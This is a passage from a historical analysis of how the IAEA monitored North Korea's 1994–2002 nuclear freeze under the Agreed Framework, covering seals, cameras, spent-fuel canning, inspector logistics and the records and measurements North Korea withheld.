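The IAEA had not signed the Agreed Framework, so it sought authority from its own governing bodies and the United Nations. On 4 November 1994, the president of the Security Council, in a statement on behalf of its members, asked the agency to take whatever steps it considered necessary to monitor the freeze, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *3451st Meeting* (1994). The IAEA's Board of Governors authorised the work on 11 November.

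The Council described the freeze as a voluntary measure that went beyond North Korea's treaty obligations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to run reactors and even separate plutonium, as long as the IAEA can inspect the material. The Council nevertheless held that monitoring the freeze was part of the IAEA's work under the safeguards agreement, which it called "binding and in force". It also asked the agency to verify full compliance with that agreement, but only the freeze had a deadline.

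The IAEA regarded freeze monitoring as part of its wider rights under the safeguards agreement. North Korea disagreed. It had claimed a special position since suspending its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, and it now maintained that the safeguards agreement did not apply to the frozen plants and that inspectors were there only because the Agreed Framework allowed them to monitor the freeze.

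The disagreement affected inspectors' daily work. The IAEA's position would allow them to measure nuclear material and take samples at the frozen plants, while North Korea's would allow it to refuse anything they did not need to confirm that the plants were idle. The liquid waste at the Radiochemical Laboratory was an obvious point of conflict because it was both part of a frozen plant and evidence of past reprocessing. North Korea treated requests to monitor it as an attempt to investigate the past ahead of schedule.

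North Korea had a reasonable case on timing. The Agreed Framework provided for ordinary inspections to resume at plants outside the freeze, which implied that they would not yet resume at the frozen ones, and it explicitly postponed full compliance. North Korea's claim that the safeguards agreement did not apply was much weaker, because it had promised in the Framework to remain in the treaty and allow the agreement's implementation. It is also hard to see how a non-binding political agreement that the IAEA had not signed could suspend North Korea's binding agreement with the agency. But the IAEA could not compel access to the buildings, so North Korea's interpretation prevailed in practice.

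### What the inspectors could reach

The public text did not list the five facilities, but the IAEA named them in its own account of its mandate. The resulting arrangements, which GAO described in 1998, divided North Korea's nuclear sites and equipment as follows:

- **Under the freeze:** the three working plants and the two unfinished reactors. North Korea could not operate or build them, and it had to let inspectors observe maintenance and any movement of nuclear material or equipment. The freeze also covered the spent rods and any parts made for the unfinished reactors.
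- **Under ordinary inspection:** the IRT research reactor, a store for fuel rods, two small experimental assemblies and about 30 places with small quantities of nuclear material. Inspectors resumed this work in March 1996. They could measure the material but could not take swipe samples, the method that had exposed the discrepancies in 1992.
- **Beyond reach in practice:** the contents of the liquid waste tanks, the two suspected waste sites and any reactor parts that North Korea had not disclosed. North Korea also decided case by case whether inspectors could enter some support buildings at the frozen sites. Undeclared plants elsewhere were outside the monitoring altogether.

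### The case for accepting the bargain

Gallucci defended the agreement at a February 1995 hearing, published as the House International Relations Committee's *North Korean Military and Nuclear Proliferation Threat*. He argued that stopping production was urgent and that the date of the special inspections mattered less. Estimates of plutonium output support him. The three reactors would have made 280 kg a year, more than 20 times the 13 kg at the top of Albright's range for past production.

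Holding North Korea only to the treaty would not have prevented that production. North Korea could have completed the larger reactors, separated their plutonium and stored it under IAEA seals while fully complying with the treaty. It could then have expelled the inspectors and turned the plutonium into bomb parts within weeks, based on the agency's assumptions.

Gallucci also told the committee that the information from special inspections "will not perish". This was a fair claim about buried waste, provided that nobody moved it, but not about the spent fuel, because some of the isotopes that inspectors needed to reconstruct the reactor's history were decaying. From 1995 the IAEA warned that the chance to verify the declaration "might be lost" unless North Korea soon agreed to preserve the evidence.

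American officials argued that the order of steps limited their losses if the agreement failed. North Korea would have received oil, help with storing its fuel and perhaps two empty reactor buildings, while its own programme would have been frozen for years. That was a good argument about the reactors, but the 8,000 spent rods stayed at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration had wanted them removed from the country at once but dropped that demand after talks resumed in August 1994. If the agreement collapsed, North Korea would still have about 25 kg of plutonium in those rods and a plant to extract it.

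### The case against

Critics objected that North Korea had broken its safeguards agreement and received reactors, oil and years of delay in return. They feared this would weaken the IAEA's authority and encourage other governments to bargain over their treaty obligations. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement* pointed out that an account of North Korea's past nuclear activities could be five years away and that dismantling of its nuclear facilities would not begin for at least ten.

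Officials replied that North Korea would not compromise on the delay, and that they had obtained the best terms available. According to American officials familiar with the talks, North Korea saw the delay as leverage to make the United States keep its side of the bargain. The delay still damaged the IAEA's authority. But the main alternative was sanctions, which North Korea had said it would treat as an act of war. Sanctions also could not have restored the information lost when North Korea unloaded the reactor.

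Niksch pointed to another weakness in the freeze, which did nothing about plutonium that North Korea might already have separated. Outside experts calculated that the new reactors' first load of fuel could yield enough plutonium for up to 70 bombs a year, and Gallucci conceded that making weapons from it was technically possible. But North Korea would first have had to reprocess the fuel, and it had promised to dismantle its only known reprocessing plant.

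Critics warned that North Korea would exploit the agreement's lack of fixed dates, and it soon did. When the IAEA asked North Korea to preserve evidence for later checking its declaration, it replied that the request was premature. GAO found that the vague timetable gave North Korea grounds for that reply.

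## November 1994 to 2002: how the freeze was monitored, plant by plant

Inspectors lived at Yongbyon throughout the freeze. They monitored the three working plants with seals and cameras, and a few times a year they photographed the two unfinished reactors to check that nobody had resumed building.

Under the IAEA's definition of the freeze, moving fuel or equipment at these plants without the agency's knowledge was a violation, so inspectors could report one without finding a plant in operation.

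According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), inspectors fitted seals to equipment throughout the working plants and checked them frequently. Where North Korea did not allow seals, inspectors visited with 20 minutes to an hour of notice. The IAEA's record of which monitoring devices North Korea removed or disabled in December 2002 is the clearest public evidence of where they were.

| Plant | Seals and cameras | Other checks | Forbidden act they would reveal |
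|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MWe reactor | Seals on equipment, cameras | Fresh fuel inventory, observed maintenance | Loading fuel, starting the reactor |
| Spent fuel pond beside the reactor | Seals on canned rods, cameras | Measurement of rods during canning | Taking rods away to reprocess them |
| Fuel rod fabrication plant | Seals on equipment and scrap | Regular visits | Making new fuel |
| Radiochemical Laboratory | Seals, cameras, later sensors on motors | Short-notice visits, observed maintenance | Starting a reprocessing line, taking separated plutonium |
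| 50 MWe and 200 MWe reactors | None reported | Photographs a few times a year | Resuming construction |

### The reactor and the fuel plant

To restart the 5 MWe reactor, North Korea first had to load about 8,000 fresh fuel rods, which meant breaking seals on the equipment and moving the rods in front of cameras. Inspectors also monitored 20 damaged spent rods that North Korea kept in dry storage at the reactor.

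In June 1998 North Korea proposed moving 8,000 fresh fuel rods, enough for one full core, from another store into the reactor building, and described the move as maintenance. The IAEA replied that the move was incompatible with the freeze and that no maintenance required it. The move would have completed one of the steps that inspectors expected to see before a restart, and so given them less warning.

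At the fabrication plant, inspectors sealed the equipment and large quantities of scrap nuclear material. In 2000 North Korea agreed to repackage uranium-bearing slag and ash for long-term storage, and by August 2001 the IAEA reported that the work was complete.

Seals at the fabrication plant could not show whether North Korea was making fuel rods somewhere else. According to an IAEA report reproduced in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1996), North Korea had made the 5 MWe reactor's first core at a pilot plant that it said it had since dismantled. But it could not have loaded rods from a hidden plant into the reactor without disturbing the seals and cameras there.

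### The Radiochemical Laboratory

The laboratory was harder to monitor because North Korea wanted to keep it in working order. The main difficulty was its mixer-settlers, machines that stir dissolved fuel with a solvent, then let the two liquids settle apart. Repeating this in stages separates the plutonium from the uranium and waste.

North Korea told the IAEA that the mixers needed frequent maintenance so that they would work if the Agreed Framework collapsed. The agency let operators run them briefly each month while inspectors watched, and made short-notice visits at other times. GAO pointed out that inspectors could not be sure the operators kept to the limit between visits.

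The solution was a set of sensors that detected vibration and magnetic signals from the mixers' motors and recorded when they ran and for how long. North Korea agreed to a demonstration in January 1996 but didn't accept installation until 1998, and then only from October of that year. The IAEA reported in August 1999 that the first part of the system was in place. Inspectors therefore had no continuous record of the mixers' use for about the first four years of the freeze.

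In May 1998 North Korea asked the IAEA to detach some of the laboratory's seals for inspection and maintenance. The agency required inspectors to watch all the work. It also prohibited operators from decontaminating anything or putting solutions into the process system, because either could destroy traces of past reprocessing. The ban on solutions also made it easier to tell maintenance from operation, since the plant cannot separate plutonium without liquids. Work began on 27 May.

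Inspectors also needed baseline photographs of the unfinished second process line, which they had found in March 1994, to detect any further construction. North Korea agreed to the photographs in January 1995, but its operators objected, and inspectors still had none that December. By 1998, according to GAO, they had a photographic baseline for all five facilities.

Inspectors also sealed and monitored a small amount of separated plutonium oxide and the plutonium in the waste tanks. The seals protected the oxide powder well but the liquid waste much less, because the tanks were connected to pipes that inspectors could not check.

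### The unfinished reactors

Photographs worked well at the 50 MWe and 200 MWe reactors because construction is slow and hard to hide. Inspectors visited three or four times a year, each time taking new pictures and comparing them with earlier ones. Work could have gone on for three or four months before the IAEA saw it, but finishing either reactor would have taken far longer.

Pictures of the buildings couldn't show whether North Korea was making reactor parts elsewhere. The IAEA therefore also monitored parts that North Korea presented, mainly graphite blocks for the 50 MWe reactor. In January 1997 North Korea showed inspectors about half the blocks the reactor needed, and a year later it presented some more.

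### Canning the spent fuel

The spent rods required much more work than any of the plants. Their cladding, an alloy of magnesium and zirconium, corrodes quickly in water, so operators normally reprocess this type of fuel after a fairly short time in a pond. The Agreed Framework prohibited reprocessing in North Korea, and the US Department of Energy took on the job of packing the rods into sealed cans.

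The pond was in poor condition. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1997), North Korea's water treatment system failed on its first day, and the rods then sat in untreated water for more than six months. The water was murky with algae and other suspended material. Jon Wolfsthal, a former Energy Department official, called it "a nuclear engineer's nightmare" at a briefing published as *Presentations by David Albright* (2000). The rods stood in containers stacked three deep, and radioactive material had built up in the stagnant water.

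Delays made this worse. Early sampling found about 2.5 cm of sludge from the corroding fuel on the bottom of the pond. The American team then waited eight months for funding and permission to enter the country, and when it arrived in September 1995, the sludge was up to 15 cm deep. The department had expected to clear the water and vacuum up the sludge in about a month for $2.1 million. The work took about five months and cost $2.44 million.

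In September 1995 the IAEA also asked North Korea for small changes to the new storage racks so that inspectors could seal the cans in them under water. Canning began at the end of April 1996.

*Getting Back to Go* (Wolfsthal, 2003) describes how workers canned the fuel. They used 400 stainless steel cans, each holding about 20 rods. They closed each lid with a ring of about 20 bolts, removed the water through a valve, filled the can with argon and a little oxygen to slow further corrosion, and returned it to the pond. The fuel contained 25 kg of plutonium, an average of about 60 grams per can.

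During canning, inspectors took a basic gamma reading of each rod to confirm that it had been in a reactor, and weighed it to confirm that it was uranium metal. These checks would expose a steel dummy or a fresh rod, but could not show how much plutonium a rod contained. North Korea refused to allow the measurements that would have shown this. The IAEA and the Energy Department recorded how many rods went into each numbered can, and inspectors sealed the cans in their racks.

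Canning made the fuel much easier to monitor. Inspectors had depended on cameras to watch thousands of rods in an open pond. Once the rods were canned, anyone who wanted the fuel had to break a seal and then, in view of a camera, either open a bolted can under water or lift out the whole can, which weighed well over 100 kg.

The Americans had to bring in almost everything they used. By mid-April 1997 the department had sent more than 200 tons of equipment and supplies through Beijing, at a cost of $6.78 million. Power cuts and visa problems slowed the work, and it stopped for two months after a North Korean submarine entered South Korean waters in autumn 1996. GAO linked the stoppage only indirectly to the incident. The team lived in a guesthouse, watched by a guard with an AK-47, and worked at the pond until six in the evening. Wolfsthal recalled that, apart from a few short gaps, some Americans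 were always there.

The team had canned 75 per cent of the rods by mid-April 1997 and 97 per cent by late April 1998, when North Korea suspended the work. It linked finishing the canning to progress on the Agreed Framework. In June it told the IAEA that the remaining rods were corroding and that it would have to can or reprocess them. It also linked its maintenance at the Radiochemical Laboratory to the possibility of reprocessing.

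The rods still outside the cans contained 0.75 kg of plutonium (three per cent of 25 kg), less than a tenth of a significant quantity. But reprocessing even that amount would have ended the freeze and put the laboratory back into operation. Canning the last rods removed North Korea's best technical argument for reprocessing them.

At the end of April 2000, American and North Korean workers finished canning all the rods they could retrieve. Wolfsthal put the total at 7,924. This is more than the roughly 7,700 rods in the core in 1994, so it probably includes some that North Korea had discharged earlier. Broken pieces remained at the bottom of the pond, but the IAEA judged them too few to pose a significant proliferation risk.

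The department first estimated that treating the water and canning the fuel would cost $10.2 million. By April 1997 it had received $25.8 million, and a quarter of the rods still had to be canned. It also raised its estimate for later maintenance and monitoring from $1 million a year to $5 million.

### The resident inspectors

The IAEA had kept inspectors at Yongbyon since May 1994, when North Korea unloaded the reactor. Before the freeze, the agency had told North Korea that cameras and seals were only part of its system and that inspectors also had to visit regularly. Because inspectors lived on site, they could check unsealed equipment within an hour and watch maintenance whenever it took place.

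The number of inspectors depended mainly on the canning. The IAEA kept three or four at the site in 1996 and usually four in 1997. It planned to reduce the team to two in 1998, but kept three to observe the maintenance at the laboratory. In March 1999, with canning almost complete, it decided two would be enough. An IAEA official had told GAO that two was the minimum for credible monitoring.

Inspectors lived in a simple guesthouse and typically stayed for two weeks, according to an IAEA article. The North Koreans treated them with respect, and they never feared for their safety. The Mail & Guardian called their work "usually tedious".

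Filling four posts with two-week stays takes about 100 trips a year, and North Korea had to approve each inspector and issue a visa. It had accepted ten more inspectors by March 1995 and agreed to another nine in 1996. The IAEA began giving two weeks' notice of each inspector's arrival to avoid visa delays. The two sides held technical meetings about twice a year to discuss practical problems that inspectors could not settle on site.

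The inspectors' communications with Vienna were poor at first, and the IAEA raised the problem in these talks. North Korea agreed in June 1996 to improve communications, and the agency reported better contact the following year.

The monitoring cost about $5 million in 1995 and $6.7 million in 1996, when canning required more inspectors. The fuel oil supplied to North Korea in 1996 cost $65.2 million, about ten times as much. The IAEA had no earlier operation to compare its costs with, because it had never monitored a site continuously before.

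### How long interference could have gone unnoticed

The cameras probably stored their pictures at Yongbyon. The IAEA's reports to its General Conference, the yearly meeting of its member states, do not mention any system for sending pictures to Vienna between 1995 and 2001. Before the freeze, inspectors had changed the cameras' tapes themselves. In 1998 North Korea agreed to digital cameras, which the IAEA was introducing worldwide, but those can also store pictures on site. If the pictures stayed on site, headquarters depended on the inspectors to report what the cameras had recorded.

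Inspectors would have found a cut seal or a dead camera the next time they checked it. GAO describes the checks as frequent but gives no interval. The events of December 2002 don't show how quickly inspectors would have caught secret tampering, because North Korea announced its plans and asked inspectors to be present.

If North Korea had secretly run the reactor at 20 megawatts for a week before the next check, it would have produced 126 grams of plutonium (0.9 grams per megawatt-day × 20 megawatts × 7 days). That plutonium would still have been inside highly radioactive rods in the reactor. To make a significant quantity at that rate, North Korea would have had to run the reactor secretly and without a break for nearly 15 months.

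The spent fuel was a more urgent concern because it already contained plutonium. North Korea needed the contents of about 128 cans to get 8 kg of it. Wolfsthal estimated that technicians could safely open and empty at most eight to ten cans a day, so this would take 13 to 16 days, or up to four times as long given the condition of the equipment in 2003. Carrying the cans away unopened would have been faster, but Wolfsthal thought this unlikely because the equipment for opening them was at the pond. After removing the fuel, North Korea would still have had to reprocess it in a laboratory that inspectors were also monitoring.

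### What the IAEA reported each year

The IAEA wrote little about the freeze in its yearly reports and much more about its inability to verify North Korea's 1992 declaration of nuclear material.

| Report | On the freeze | On the declaration or possible diversion |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1995 | Plants "were not in operation" and construction "had stopped" | North Korea had yet to allow verification |
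| IAEA, 1996, in the UN Security Council note | Agency "maintains a continuous inspector presence" | Chance to verify "might be lost" |
| IAEA, 1997 | Inspectors "remain on a continuous basis" | "inability to conclude that there has been no diversion" |
| IAEA, 1998 | Agency "maintains the continuous presence of inspectors" | "inability to conclude that there has been no diversion" |
| IAEA, 1999 | Agency "has continued to monitor the freeze" | "continuing inability to verify" the declaration |
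| IAEA, 2000 | Agency "has maintained a continuous inspector presence" | No progress on "key issues" |
| IAEA, 2001 | Agency "has continued to maintain a continuous inspector presence" | "still unable to verify the correctness and completeness" |

The IAEA did not record a restart or any resumed construction in any of these reports. In 1998, it told GAO that its monitoring provided assurance that operations and construction at all five facilities had stopped.

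The agency's statements about diversion are consistent with that assurance. They reflect its doubts about how much plutonium North Korea had in 1992, and the agency could confirm that the plants were idle without resolving those doubts.

### From intact seals to idle plants

The evidence that the plants stayed shut is strongest for the 5 MWe reactor. To run it secretly, North Korea would have had to load thousands of rods, defeat seals and cameras, and keep inspectors living nearby from noticing. A running reactor would also have been hard to hide from the American team, which worked at the pond beside it almost continuously until April 2000.

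There is also good evidence that North Korea did not reprocess the 8,000 spent rods. It would have had to move them out of the pond and through the laboratory, past separate seals and cameras in each place. The evidence is weaker for smaller activities at the laboratory. Without inspectors knowing, operators could have run the mixers for longer than the IAEA allowed in the early years, or moved liquid waste through the pipes. Neither activity would have given North Korea the plutonium in the sealed fuel.

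American intelligence provided a separate check, but the public record contains few details. Wolfsthal wrote in January 2003 that American officials were confident they could detect the start of reprocessing, and possibly the movement of fuel from the pond, and he thought they would also see the reactor restart. He was describing what the United States could detect, and published no satellite images of idle plants from the 1990s. He also wrote, incorrectly, that no maintenance took place at the laboratory during the freeze. State Department officials told GAO in 1998 that the nuclear programme remained frozen, though they had an interest in defending the agreement.

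The absence of heat could have supported the same conclusion, since the reactor gives off about 20 megawatts of heat when it runs. But in April 1998 North Korea asked to build an oil-fired boiler at the reactor site, to produce electricity and heating using the turbines and generators already there. The IAEA did not object, on the understanding that inspectors could visit the boiler and related buildings. If North Korea built the boiler, steam or heat in a satellite image might have come from it instead of the reactor, and the inspectors' visits would have been the simplest way to tell.

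North Korea's actions after the freeze also suggest that the reactor had been idle. In December 2002 it told inspectors that it needed one to two months to restart the reactor. In January 2003 Wolfsthal cited press accounts, based on North Korean statements, that operators had loaded 2,000 fresh rods, about a quarter of a full core. A reactor running in secret would already have contained fuel.

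## 1995 to 2002: the measurements and records North Korea withheld

For seven years the IAEA asked North Korea for measurements and records that would help determine how much plutonium it had separated before 1992, or at least for steps to preserve the evidence. North Korea refused most of these requests, arguing that the Agreed Framework did not yet require it to comply.

### Seventeen rounds of talks

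IAEA and North Korean officials held 17 rounds of technical talks between November 1994 and November 2001 but, according to the IAEA, made no progress on the key issues.

North Korea tied its talks with the IAEA to progress on the new reactors. In April 1995 it invited an IAEA team to Pyongyang for early May, then said there was little point in meeting while its negotiations with the United States over the reactors were stalled. In the summer of 1997 the IAEA expected no useful meeting until KEDO broke ground at the reactor site. KEDO did so that August, and the talks resumed in October but made no progress on the main issues.

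| Rounds | Dates | What North Korea granted around then | New refusals or delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Nov 1994, Jan 1995 | Seals and cameras | Measuring the liquid waste and the plutonium in the spent fuel |
| 3 | Sept 1995 | Checks that the stored rods were spent fuel | Discussing the IAEA's paper on preserving evidence |
| 4–6 | Jan, June, Sept 1996 | Inspections outside the freeze, more inspectors | Discussing waste sites and a dismantled pilot plant |
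| 7–8 | Jan, Oct 1997 | A look at some graphite blocks | Regular visits to support buildings |
| 9–10 | Feb, June 1998 | Digital cameras, sensors on the mixers | Swipe samples at the research reactor |
| 11–12 | Oct 1998, Mar 1999 | A longer list of records | Preserving anything other than records |
| 13–14 | Dec 1999, May 2000 | Access to records so that inspectors could list them | Agreeing how to preserve them |
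| 15–16 | Nov 2000, May 2001 | Visits to some support buildings | Seals on the records |
| 17 | Nov 2001 | A visit to an isotope laboratory | Starting to verify the 1992 declaration |

Most of what North Korea allowed helped inspectors confirm that the plants were idle, while much of what it refused could have revealed its past nuclear activities. The disputes over support buildings and reactor parts fit this pattern less well, because they mainly concerned what North Korea was doing, or could do, during the freeze.

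### The plutonium in the spent fuel

The IAEA had planned to measure the plutonium in the spent rods during canning, but North Korea called this premature and allowed only basic checks that the rods were spent fuel.

The total mattered because of a simple subtraction:

plutonium removed = plutonium the reactor had made − plutonium still in its fuel

Estimates of the last term were too rough to be of much use. Albright's figure of 25 kg had a margin of error of 8 kg either way, about as much as the 6 to 9 kg that North Korea might have separated after a secret unloading in 1989. Any such estimate also depends on assumptions about how the reactor had run, which was part of what inspectors were trying to check.

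Sealing the cans did not solve this, because an intact seal showed only that the contents had not changed since inspectors fitted it. Years later, inspectors could conclude that a can still held the same 20 or so spent rods, but they could not tell how much plutonium the rods contained. A can with 60 grams of plutonium (20 rods with 3 grams each) would have passed the same checks as a can with 20 grams (20 rods with 1 gram each).

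A measurement would also have given inspectors a baseline for remeasuring the can if the seals ever came off. Without it, they could count the rods and confirm that they were spent fuel, but they might miss a swap of heavily irradiated rods for lightly irradiated ones.

Energy Department officials told GAO that inspectors could measure the total plutonium whenever North Korea allowed it. But the IAEA also wanted to measure certain fission products, the fragments left when uranium atoms split, to work out when and how heavily the reactor had irradiated the rods. Some of these products decay within a few years, so part of that information could be lost if the measurements were delayed.

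For this purpose, analysts often compare caesium-134, which has a half-life of about two years, with caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years. The fraction of caesium-134 left after t years is roughly 2^(−t/2.06). For rods that left the reactor in May 1994, that is about 64 per cent in September 1995, 7 per cent in mid-2002 and 2.5 per cent in mid-2005. Rods discharged in the spring of 1989 would have had about 12 per cent left in 1995 and 1 per cent in 2002.

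The IAEA believed that some rods discharged before 1994 might hold critical evidence of the reactor's history. Because their irradiation had stopped earlier, these rods could show the reactor's state at that time, but their isotopes had also been decaying for longer.

Once those isotopes are too weak to measure from outside the rods, analysts have to take rods apart. GAO expected that this would require removing them from storage, shipping them out of North Korea and dissecting them, with radiation protection at every step. The IAEA had warned in 1995, in a report reproduced by the UN Security Council, that later measurements of the plutonium would be less accurate and could require opening the cans at significant cost.

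The IAEA eventually prepared a plutonium counter for the canned fuel. Its annual report on North Korea, *Aplicación del Acuerdo de Salvaguardias entre el Organismo y la República Popular* (2002), records that three North Korean officials watched staff calibrate the counter in Britain that March. North Korea had still not agreed to begin the measurements when monitoring ended nine months later.

### The liquid waste

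Measuring the plutonium in the Radiochemical Laboratory's waste tanks could provide a separate estimate of past reprocessing. Reprocessing never recovers all the plutonium, so some goes into the waste. If a plant loses a tenth of its plutonium this way, 100 grams in the tanks would imply that about a kilogram had passed through the plant.

That calculation works only if all the waste is still there. If operators had drained half the tanks, inspectors would have found 50 grams and inferred half a kilogram. Adding water does less harm because it lowers the concentration without changing the total or the isotope ratios, and inspectors can correct for it by measuring the volume.

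Adding other waste is worse because it changes the ratios. If the plutonium in one batch is 2.5 per cent plutonium-240 and the plutonium in another is 1 per cent, a mixture with equal amounts of plutonium from each would contain 1.75 per cent, which matches neither batch. Inspectors could not tell from that figure alone whether the plutonium came from one campaign or two.

From January 1995 the IAEA asked to measure the waste so that it could detect any movement. It wanted to install electromanometers, which calculate a liquid's level and density from its pressure. The pressure difference between two points a known height apart gives the density, and the pressure near the bottom then gives the level. If a tank held two metres of waste 1.2 times as dense as water, adding half a metre of water would raise the level to 2.5 metres and cut the density to about 1.16 times that of water. Draining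 would lower the level without changing the density.

The gauges could not have identified isotopes, so inspectors would still have needed samples. But steady readings would have given them good grounds to believe that a sample taken years later came from the original waste.

According to GAO, the IAEA could not check North Korea's statement that the valves on the tanks' pipes were closed, and without the gauges it would not know whether anyone was tampering with the waste. Nothing in the IAEA's reports suggests that it caught North Korea tampering, but any later result from the tanks would have been open to dispute.

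North Korea also refused samples and measurements elsewhere in the laboratory, and by 1999 it was refusing to let the IAEA seal some parts of the process. In February 1998 it refused to allow swipe samples from the research reactor's hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material, saying that its safeguards agreement was not fully in force. Those samples might have helped test its claim that some of the odd plutonium came from a 1975 experiment with research reactor fuel.

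Maintenance could damage this evidence too. In June 1998 North Korea asked to run a hydraulic test of the mixer-settlers. The IAEA withheld approval until it could establish that the test would not remove or alter traces of past work.

### Support buildings

In November 1994 North Korea said that some technical buildings at the frozen sites now served other purposes, and the IAEA left them out of the freeze. Under the agreed procedures, the agency expected to visit them from time to time to confirm their new use.

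North Korea later argued that it had agreed to freeze only buildings directly connected with the nuclear programme. It was willing to consider visits to other buildings case by case, but did not accept that inspectors had a right to them. The disputed buildings were at the 5 MWe reactor, the fabrication plant and the Radiochemical Laboratory.

Regular visits would have shown whether North Korea was using these buildings for work that the freeze prohibited, such as making or storing equipment. Without those visits, the IAEA could verify the freeze at the main buildings but only partly at the sites around them. State Department and arms control officials told GAO that they had no evidence of misuse. They worried more about the precedent, because North Korea could use the same argument to keep inspectors out of more important places.

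This was one of the few disputes in which North Korea made some concessions. The IAEA had visited some of the buildings by August 2001, and its officials saw others at the reactor in August 2002. These visits were useful, but a visit in 2001 could reveal little about how North Korea had used a building in 1996.

### Parts for the unfinished reactors

The IAEA also asked how many parts North Korea had already made for the two larger reactors and where those parts were. If North Korea had a complete set in storage, it could finish a reactor sooner after resuming construction.

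North Korea said it had made about half the graphite blocks for the 50 MWe reactor and none for the 200 MWe reactor. It said it had stopped making parts in July 1993 because it had begun discussing replacement reactors with the United States.

The IAEA found this hard to reconcile with the construction schedule. In January 1995 the American defence secretary told Congress that North Korea had been expected to finish the 50 MWe reactor that year and the larger one in 1996. On that timetable, all the graphite and fuel-handling machines for the smaller reactor should have been ready. GAO reported that the IAEA could not rule out that North Korea had hidden some parts.

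North Korea's account could have been true. The expected completion dates may have been too early, and a government that thought it was about to get new reactors had a reason to stop making parts for the old design. But North Korea refused to let inspectors sample the graphite it did show them, even though samples could have supported its account.

Reactor graphite has to be extremely pure, because traces of elements such as boron absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. A sample from the graphite blocks would have shown whether they were fit for a reactor, and the IAEA was still asking for one in August 2000. Without it, inspectors could monitor the blocks but could not confirm that they were the real components.

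### The operating records

Some of the most useful evidence was in written records. A reactor's power log shows how much heat it produced, which analysts can use to estimate how much plutonium it made. Fuel records show when rods entered and left the reactor, and a reprocessing plant's records show how much fuel it dissolved. Inspectors could compare these records with the rods and the waste.

The IAEA gave North Korea a detailed paper in September 1995 on the information it had to preserve. North Korea replied in June 1996 with a paper that covered only facilities inspectors were already visiting, gave limited information even about those, and proposed no way to preserve the evidence.

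Two especially important gaps were the nuclear waste sites and the pilot plant where North Korea had made the reactor's first core. North Korea said it would discuss them only when "the time comes". The IAEA replied that it could not treat this information separately, because evidence from those places was crucial to checking the declaration. Blix told the Security Council in November 1996 that the agency could not give any assurance that North Korea was preserving what inspectors needed.

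In October 1998 North Korea produced a fuller list of documents, with their titles, the periods they covered and short descriptions. The IAEA compared it with its own requirements and found it incomplete. From February 2000 inspectors could see records and start listing them, but North Korea rejected a request to put the records under seal.

A list of records can reveal that a file is missing, but it offers much less protection against someone rewriting a page unless inspectors have also copied the contents. Sealed originals are better evidence because the operator cannot alter them after learning what the inspectors measured. Mohamed ElBaradei, who succeeded Blix as director general in 1997, warned the IAEA's board in November 1998 that verification would be "difficult, if not impossible" unless North Korea preserved the information in a way the agency could check.

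The records that North Korea handed over years later had never been under IAEA seal, so analysts had to judge from their contents whether they were genuine.

### North Korea's case for waiting

The clause that postponed full compliance gave North Korea a serious argument, and KEDO was far behind schedule. North Korea called the IAEA's demands "excessive" and said that any steps to preserve information should keep pace with the rest of the agreement. It also pointed out that monitoring the freeze already protected some evidence, and that North Korea had previously given the agency a lot of information.

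The State Department maintained that full cooperation with the freeze included preserving evidence "by definition", but its officials conceded to GAO that the text did not mention this. They considered it implicit because North Korea would need the evidence to show that it had complied.

North Korea's argument is strongest against sampling the waste or measuring the plutonium, because either could have started the investigation it had negotiated to postpone. The argument is much weaker against sealing the records or fitting gauges to the waste tanks, because neither would have forced North Korea to explain its past nuclear activity early. Inspectors could have sealed the records without reading them, and the gauges would have recorded only what happened to the waste from then on.

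North Korea promised to provide the information when the time came and said this amounted to cooperation. IAEA officials did not consider the promise an adequate guarantee. Even if North Korea meant to keep it, isotopes would decay in the meantime.

The refusals also preserved North Korea's leverage over the United States. Starting verification early would have reduced that leverage before the reactors arrived, so North Korea might have refused even if it had nothing to hide.

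A senior State Department official told GAO in November 1997 that North Korea's lack of cooperation over past evidence created "no real problem" for monitoring the freeze in the short term, but might later stop work on the reactors.

### Three to four years of work

In September 2000, the IAEA estimated that verification would take three to four years if North Korea cooperated fully. GAO's list of the tasks makes that estimate plausible. Inspectors would have to reconstruct the reactor's history, measure the spent fuel, analyse the waste and visit the suspected waste sites. They would also have to look for undeclared reactor parts, translate and authenticate the records, and follow up any new leads.

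The IAEA proposed a start in May 2001. It would check the Isotope Production Laboratory, which North Korea said had been involved in the early stages of its nuclear programme, and measure the plutonium in the canned fuel. The agency expected these first steps to take up to a year.

At the last round of talks, that November, North Korea declined to begin promptly, citing delays in carrying out the Agreed Framework. It did allow a visit to the laboratory, which inspectors made in January 2002. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Pressure and Assurances Fail to Restart US-North Korea Talks* (2002) quotes an IAEA statement calling it "a visit, not an inspection". ElBaradei called the visit a small but welcome step.

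In April 2002 the IAEA learned that KEDO planned to deliver the first key nuclear components in mid-2005. North Korea had to be in full compliance before that delivery. A verification starting in August 2002 would have finished too late, in August 2005 if it took three years or August 2006 if it took four. The agency warned that further delay could hold up the reactors considerably.

The original timetable was probably too tight as well. In 1994 American officials expected verification to begin in about 1999 and the reactors to be ready in 2003. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that by early 2002 nobody expected the reactors before 2007. That was at least a year and a half after the components were due. A similar gap in the original plan would have required the components to arrive by about mid-2001, but three to four years of checking from 1999 would have lasted until 2002 or 2003.

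North Korea would not start verification because the reactors were late, even though waiting would delay them further. It also accused the United States of failing to provide promised electricity and other compensation. The Bush administration was pressing for full inspections to resume promptly. The IAEA tried repeatedly in 2002 to arrange another round of talks with verification on the agenda, but North Korea did not agree to one.

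## 1998 to 2002: suspected nuclear work outside the frozen plants

While the IAEA argued with North Korea over waste tanks and records at Yongbyon, American intelligence agencies suspected secret nuclear work at sites that no inspector visited. In 1998 they thought North Korea was tunnelling into a mountain at Kumchang-ri to build a reactor, but American teams sent there found empty tunnels. In 2002 they concluded that North Korea was trying to enrich uranium, which would give it bomb material without a reactor. North Korea denied this for years, then in 2010 showed American visitors a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges.

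The freeze monitoring did not cover undeclared sites, so American intelligence did most of the searching for hidden plants. It relied on satellite images and reports of what North Korea was buying.

### The alarm over Kumchang-ri

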